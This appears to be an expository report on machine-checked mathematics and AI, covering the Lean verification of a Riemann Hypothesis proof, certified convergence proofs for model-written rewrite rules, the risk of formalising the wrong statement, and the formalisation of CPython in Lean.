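The next day, the Lean community certified the proof. Its statement, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answers four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out nine days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

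1. **Does the formal statement match the informal one?** Mathlib already contained the statement, and experts had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that produced it.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. **Does it prove that statement?** Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement and found that they were identical.
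4. **Is the proof valid?** Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers accepted it.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. His checks also covered the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. On November 25, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. All six kernels accepted it in Rubinstein's five-hour check.

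People supplied the formal statement, much of the library beneath it and Alpöge's guidance. In other projects they have supplied even less. Anthropic reports that in an 11-day formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, Claude produced 13 million lines of Lean and people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal. By contrast, Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about 500,000 lines long, took people 20 work-years.

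A machine check establishes that a theorem is true but does not explain why. By November 22, Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof with the help of three AI systems. The guide still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove.

### Certified convergence for rules that a model writes

A checker can also make a language model useful for writing rewrite rules. Other programs verify the rules once, and an ordinary rewriter then applies them to terms of any size, so the model doesn't have to rewrite any terms itself.

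Suppose a model proposes three rules for simplifying sums with minus signs:

- x+0 → x
- −(−x) → x
- −(x+y) → (−x)+(−y)

Counting operators cannot prove that this system terminates, because the third rule adds one, but assigning weights can. Each number or letter weighs 1, a sum weighs 1 more than its parts combined, and a minus sign doubles the weight of the expression it applies to. If the two parts of the sum in the third rule weigh x and y, the left-hand side weighs 2x+2y+2 and the right-hand side 2x+2y+1. The other two rules also lower the weight, so the system terminates.

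To test confluence, we only need to check terms in which two left-hand sides overlap. The first rule rewrites one such term, −(x+0), to −x, while the third rewrites it to (−x)+(−0). No rule applies to either result, so the system is not confluent. Adding the rule −0 → 0 fixes this, because (−x)+(−0) now becomes (−x)+0 and then −x. The new rule also lowers the weight, and all the other overlaps lead to a common term, so the four rules are convergent.

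Knuth-Bendix completion automates such repairs. It turns each pair of results that cannot be rewritten to a common term into a new rule, then checks the larger system again. Amadio notes that a person may have to choose the direction of a rule or the ordering that proves termination. In one of his examples, a simple version of the method adds rules forever but succeeds if one rule is reversed.

Finding weights can be difficult, but checking them takes only a few comparisons. Certified tools exploit this difference. A prover such as AProVE searches for a termination proof and writes it as a certificate, which a second program, CeTA, checks. Nagele and Thiemann explain in *Certification of Confluence Proofs using CeTA* that CeTA either certifies the proof or reports why it rejected it. Each of its checks has a formal proof in Isabelle that whatever passes is valid. IsaFoR/CeTA reports an older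 test on 2,132 rewriting systems in which CeTA certified 1,395 proofs from AProVE, taking an average of 0.05 seconds each.

Certification matters because provers sometimes give incorrect answers. The organisers of the Confluence Competition (CoCo, 2025) excluded one tool from a category's results for this reason. CeTA can check both proofs and disproofs of confluence, according to CoCo's *CeTA 3.9* (2026).

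The search for a proof can also fail. In a comparison reported in *Automated Analysis of Logically Constrained Rewrite Systems using crest* (2025), the confluence prover CSI left 115 of 566 systems undecided. *Towards Term-based Verification of Diagrammatic Equivalence* (2026) describes a rewriting system for diagrams. AProVE and several confluence provers helped with early versions of its rules but never produced a certificate. The system's developers suspect that their inexperience with the tools was partly to blame.

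Convergence also guarantees that each term has one normal form, but not that this form is correct. The rule x+0 → 0 is convergent on its own but false. Each rule therefore needs a separate check that its two sides are equal, by a solver or in Lean. Pal and colleagues ran this check on the Halide rules that language models wrote. The models' rules complemented those from a systematic search. These rules were for equality saturation, which doesn't require convergence.

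Other researchers have asked language models for arguments about termination. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) tested leading models on programs from a software verification competition. When a model predicted that a program would run forever, it also had to describe an infinite run in a form that a verifier could check. The models often predicted termination well but frequently failed to produce a valid description. Without one, a correct prediction counts toward the model's success rate but doesn't prove that the program runs forever. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (2026) concerns ranking functions, which play the same role for programs as weights do for rewriting rules.

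None of these works combines model-written rules with certified proofs of both termination and confluence, although the necessary tools exist.

### Proving the wrong statement

The kernel checks whether a proof fits a statement, not whether the statement is the intended one. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ+bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Buzzard gives this attempt to state it in Lean:

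`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³+0³ = 0³. This mistake would be discovered because the statement has no valid proof. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. A theorem that accidentally assumes n is both at least 3 and less than 3 has a valid proof, but only because no n meets both conditions.

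There is little recent evidence on how often models make such errors. In 2022, Yuhuai Wu and colleagues found that OpenAI's Codex perfectly translated about a quarter of a set of competition problems into Isabelle. Models have improved so much since then that this figure is of little use for judging current ones.

According to the Xena post, 290 of the mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, but in about 38 cases (13%) the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, while the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code always stated the main theorem, so the 13% is not an error rate for translation into Lean. Still, a reader who assumed that the accompanying code proved a paper's main theorem would often be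 wrong.

In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), an AI agent had to write a precise account of an existing algorithm, with proofs. Its statement of one key property was "almost correct", and some of its other statements were self-contradictory.

A formal statement is hardest to check when it depends on long definitions. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions for the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. He considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was much safer because it was already in Mathlib.

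*Turing Agent* (2026) uses one agent to translate a mathematical claim into a formal statement and another to prove it. Lean can find errors in the proof, but no kernel can check whether the formal statement captures the intended meaning. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support formalising mathematics on a large scale but warn that doing it badly is likely to cause lasting damage.

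### Problems without a proof or a specification

Even with the right statement, a model may not find a proof. In *OEIS Open* (2026), AI agents try to prove or disprove conjectures about integer sequences in Lean. On the full set, each attempt ends when the agent succeeds, spends $50 or has worked for 72 hours. An agent that reaches a limit leaves the conjecture open, which is safer than giving a wrong answer but leaves the user without a result.

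Many tasks, such as writing a fair summary or translating with the right tone, have no formal statement to prove. Even ordinary software often lacks an exact specification. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) explains that Python has no precise written definition. In practice, the language is defined by the behavior of CPython, the program that runs most Python code.

Andrews and Zhang had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite parts of CPython in Lean, line by line. They tested each copy against CPython on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. The proofs cover the Lean copies, and only the tests connect those copies to CPython itself. By November 9, 2026, a second agent had reviewed and accepted the work on 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython. The project also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter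 or corrupt its memory. A model's program can therefore also fail because of a fault in the interpreter that runs it.
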